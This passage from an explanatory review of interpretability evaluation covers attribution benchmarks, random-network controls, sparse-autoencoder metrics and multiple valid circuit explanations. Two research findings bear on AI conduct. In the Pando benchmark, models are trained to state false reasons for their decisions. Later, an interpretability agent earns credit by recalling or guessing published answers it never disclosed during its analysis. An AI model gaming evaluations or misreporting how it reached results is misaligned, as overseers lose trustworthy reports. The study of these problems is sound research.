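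On SQuAD 2.0, a question set based on Wikipedia, the plain gradient picked out the key sentence 75% of the time for one model and 91% for the other. Random scores picked it out about 25% of the time. LIME's rates were 58% and 70%, but it used only 100 altered texts per explanation. Rychener and colleagues estimated that using the default of 5,000 would take close to 200 days.

Their own check casts doubt on their argument that a model which succeeds at this task must base its prediction on the key sentence. One model's outputs are nearly always close to 0 or 1, and removing the key sentence lowered them by only 0.62 on average. So in about 38% of cases, the model still predicted that the text contained the answer without the key sentence. On Reddit posts, the figure was about 46%.

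The key sentence may still have mattered in those cases, because the model may have used it when it was present and something else when it was not, as with "great" and "superb". Or the model may have responded all along to another sentence that shared words with the question. The key sentence alone was nearly always enough for a "yes", which fits both possibilities.

This affects the benchmark's scores. For the same model, the gradient identified the key sentence in 75% of cases, but removing that sentence changed the prediction in only 62%. In at least 12% of cases, the benchmark scored the gradient as correct for identifying a sentence whose removal did not change the prediction. QUACKIE's answer key describes what a competent reader needs to answer the question, so it has some of the same weakness as human annotations. Bastings and colleagues' answer key is more reliable because they checked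 that their models almost always followed the planted rule.

### Planted rules and misleading explanations

A tool that looks inside a model may seem useful even when we could have learned as much by asking the model. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed the *Pando* benchmark to distinguish what we learn by using such a tool from what we learn by asking. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each input has ten fields, such as colour and horsepower, and each model follows a random decision tree that uses one to four of these fields. One group of models learned to state the true rule as the reason for each answer. Another learned to state a false rule based on entirely different fields, and a third learned to give no reasons.

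GPT-5.1 then received ten of a model's decisions, in most conditions along with one tool's output, and wrote the rule the model seemed to follow. GPT-4.1 applied that rule to 90 new inputs. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of GPT-4.1's predictions that matched the model's decisions. The last column shows how well the written rule named the right fields, as an F1 score, for models trained without reasons.

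| Information besides the ten decisions | No reasons | True reasons | False reasons | Right fields, no reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 |
| The model's own reason, after the prompt "yes, because" or "no, because" | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 |
| Relevance patching, a related method | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| Logit lens, which reads each layer's state as a prediction of words | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 62.1 |
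| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 |

Asking a model for its reasons worked better than any tool when the reasons were true, but slightly worse than having only the ten decisions when the reasons were false. The gradient methods helped in all three conditions, and the other tools made almost no difference or did slight harm.

The gains in accuracy are small, partly because a predictor needs the exact thresholds as well as the fields. Relevance patching improved the choice of fields by 17 points but predictions by only 5. A simple program that assumed the rule was a decision tree, and averaged over trees that fitted the ten decisions, scored 77.1% on models without reasons. This is about as good as the gradient, although the program used no information from inside the models.

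Zhong and colleagues also examined what the tools' scores depended on. In the car models, whether a field belonged to the rule accounted for 56% of the variation in relevance patching scores beyond what the field's name and value explained. For the logit lens this figure was 2%, and 47% of the variation came from which field was being scored. Like a probe, the logit lens detected what the input contained, whether or not the model used it for the decision.

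The answer key in *Pando* covers the rule that a model follows from input to output, but not how the network computes that rule. Zhong and colleagues do not claim that their models store explicit trees. Testing an account of internal steps requires a network whose parts have known roles. InterpBench, a 2024 benchmark, provides such networks by planting known circuits in partly artificial transformers.

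### Random networks as a control

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions of its brain that seemed to respond. They had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with a BERT whose weights are random. The experiment passes 300 sentences from film reviews through this network, averages the token vectors at each layer, and finds some components that correlate with the sentiment of the sentence at p < 0.05. A simple probe also predicts sentiment better than one would expect from an untrained network.

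Among 100 components unrelated to sentiment, about five will correlate with it at p < 0.05 by chance, and a standard correction for multiple tests should remove these correlations. Early probes succeeded even on untrained encoders because they could still detect which words were in the input, and this probe probably succeeds for the same reason.

The paper turns the comparison with untrained networks into a statistical test. The researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B randomised copies of it, records a score for each, and computes

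p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random copies match the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty copies are enough to reach p < 0.05 if none matches it.

With 1,000 film-review sentences and 100 random copies, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is already available from the identity of the words. The test measures what the trained network adds to that.

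A third experiment used place names and Pythia-160m. The word vectors predicted latitude and longitude with an R² of about 0.45 before any layer had processed them, and about 0.38 after they passed through random layers. The last trained layers gave significantly better predictions than the random ones, which is evidence that the model learned some geography beyond what its word vectors contain.

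In the geography experiment, the copies kept the trained word vectors and had random weights only in the later layers. If the word vectors had also been random, the test would have shown whether training mattered at all, but not whether the later layers contributed anything. The choice of null model can also make a test too easy. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve physical equations, found that every concept easily passed a comparison with shuffled labels. Shuffling destroys the smoothness that even an untrained network's output has, so the paper uses untrained networks for the comparison instead.

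Random parts of a trained model can also be too easy a control. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small Qwen model that answers questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. This shows that the model needs the 12 neurons, but not that they hold facts about capitals. Giving them the values they had on other questions also had almost no effect, because their values hardly vary between questions, which suggests that they contain nothing about any particular city.

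### Readable features in untrained models

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. A language model described the autoencoders' features, and the researchers scored the descriptions by fuzzing, one of the tests Chen examined. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores were near chance only for a control in which each word received a new random vector every time it appeared.

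The descriptions of the random networks' features can be accurate. A feature may be active only on the word "keys", for example, and a judge can easily confirm this. Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks tend to respond to one or a few tokens at every layer, whereas features in trained models respond to a wider range in later layers. A high average score shows that the features are easy to describe, but a researcher who wants to know what the model has learned also needs to measure how abstract they are.

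Other metrics distinguish trained models from random ones better. *SAEBench* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders on a trained Pythia-1B did significantly better than those on a random version on most metrics that use labelled data. But on one of these metrics, which tests whether removing features affects only the intended property, the autoencoders on the random version scored higher. Researchers should therefore include a random baseline for each metric.

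### Four kinds of failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* divides such false findings and other failures into four kinds:

- Estimation error: the result depends on the sample, the random seed or an uncorrected search through many components.
- Poor fit: even the best explanation of the permitted form describes the model badly. A linear probe would do so if the model stored grammatical number nonlinearly.
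- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- A mismatch between measurement and claim: a researcher finds that a probe can read the subject's number and reports that the model uses it to choose "are".

Larger samples and standard statistics reduce estimation error, and null models expose many mismatches. El Zini and Awad's objection to task scores is also about a mismatch. According to the paper, non-identifiability is the most fundamental of the four problems, because more data of the same kind cannot remove it.

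### Several explanations that fit equally well

A small network adapted from the paper's example shows how this happens. Two components, A and B, each copy the subject's grammatical number. The output is "are" if at least one of them signals a plural, and "is" otherwise. Suppose we test possible circuits by switching off everything outside them. Either component alone produces the right verb for every subject, so we cannot tell from the test which of them the network uses.

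The answer is both, and further interventions can show it. The table gives the verb after "The key", a singular subject.

| | No intervention | A forced to signal a plural | B forced to signal a plural |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real network | is | are | are |
| Explanation: A alone | is | are | is |
| Explanation: B alone | is | is | are |
| Explanation: A and B | is | are | are |

Only the last explanation predicts all three results. We would have rejected it if we had preferred the smallest circuit. Disabling one component at a time would miss both parallel paths, as it can miss GPT-2's backup heads. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that parallel paths like these require corrupting the whole run and restoring one component at a time.

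Choosing the right intervention was easy here because we knew the network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that fit networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly and, on average, about 536 ways to read each circuit as a series of logical steps.

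They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that matched their steps. A match counted only if it held under swaps like those in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. They still found 159 perfect matches under this stricter test, including some for each algorithm. A perfect score on that benchmark would therefore not show that the proposed algorithm is the only one that fits.

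Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks reduced the number, up to about four tasks, but still left more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks differ drastically from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

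Yavuz provides some evidence from real language models. Each question has an intermediate step. One about *The Lion King*, for example, leads through Simba to the answer, Scar. Copying 12 neurons' values from a question about the main character made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". This kind of switch occurred in 28 of 32 cases across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, and never with random neurons. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each switch the preference alone. The study is small, and it measured preferences between two words without checking what the model would write after each separate intervention.

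Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may be content with any explanation that works. But incompatible explanations can give different predictions for untried interventions, as A and B do. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices in circuit analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

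Shanklin and colleagues trace disagreement between metrics to an incomplete definition of faithfulness. Méloux and colleagues held the criterion fixed, and several explanations still met it. When several explanations fit, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them. For the two-path network before the extra interventions, this would mean reporting that either component is enough and that the evidence doesn't show which one the network uses.

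### Published explanations as the answer key

Researchers have begun to use AI agents to explain models, and they need a way to evaluate the explanations. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried comparing an agent's explanations with earlier human research. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, received the components of six circuits from published studies. It designed and ran experiments to find out what each component does, then grouped components with similar roles. GPT-5 judged which of the published descriptions each explanation matched. The agent often agreed with the experts, but no more consistently than a version of Claude that received a fixed set of results and answered in one pass.

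The published answers are not always right. One study had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent did not consistently observe this, so Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. Scoring against the published answers would penalize an agent that described the head more accurately, or one that found a different but equally valid explanation.

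An agent can also earn marks by recalling or guessing published findings instead of doing the research. When asked directly, Claude listed the attention heads in the well-known GPT-2 circuit for sentences about Mary and John, along with their published roles. It had not mentioned this knowledge during its analysis. For another task, it guessed an algorithm close to the published one without running any experiments.

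Haklay and colleagues tested how much the agent relied on memory by mixing its experimental results for the Mary and John circuit with scrambled ones. Accuracy changed little until scrambled data made up more than about 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply, so the agent was using the results at least in part. Its accuracy could have stayed stable at lower levels of noise because it relied on memory or because it could still detect the pattern in the noisy results.

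They propose a measure that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly affect the model's predictions. A grouping therefore scores higher if swaps within groups affect predictions less than swaps between groups. On a scale from −1 to 1, the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21 on five tasks, and random groupings between −0.28 and −0.18. The agent's average was close to zero on four tasks and −0.13 on the fifth. An agent can't score well by recalling a published answer, but the measure checks only which heads belong together, so an agent could group them perfectly and still describe every group wrongly.

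### Are planted mechanisms too simple?

The main objection to planted rules is that models may work differently when no rule has been planted. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) say in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* that highly controlled benchmarks, including the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, provide little insight into how frontier models behave. A natural mechanism may be spread over many components, overlap with others and depend on context. A rule about ten labelled fields appears to have none of these complications.

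Zhong and colleagues accept that they gave up some realism, but argue that their negative results are still informative because a tool that fails in a simple, favourable setting is unlikely to succeed in a harder one. This is a good reason to distrust a tool only if the planted case is easier in every way that affects it, which may not be true for sparse autoencoders. Those in *Pando* came from a public collection made for Gemma 2 before Zhong and colleagues trained their rules into the model, so they may have no features for those rules. The failure of these autoencoders is weaker evidence against sparse autoencoders in general than the failure of a tool that needs no earlier training would be against that tool.

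A method that succeeds on simple shortcuts can fail on slightly more complex ones. Gradient × input found every single-token shortcut in the LSTM but missed many two-token ones.

Štefánik and colleagues instead propose basing the answer key on a model's natural behaviour. They take olympiad mathematics problems that a strong model has solved, generate variants with different numbers or wording, and record whether the model still succeeds. Competitors must predict this from the model's internal state on the original problem. In an early trial with one model, a probe was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on the model's confidence was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This design uses realistic models and tasks, but the answer key records only whether a solution is robust, so a competitor could do well by measuring confidence without learning anything about how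 the model solves the problem.

Planting a rule in a realistic setting is a compromise between the two. Bastings and colleagues intend their procedure for developers who suspect a particular kind of shortcut. The developer plants a shortcut of that kind in the real training data, trains the same type of model, and checks which attribution method detects it. The result applies only to similar shortcuts in similar models, but those are the shortcuts the developer wants to find.
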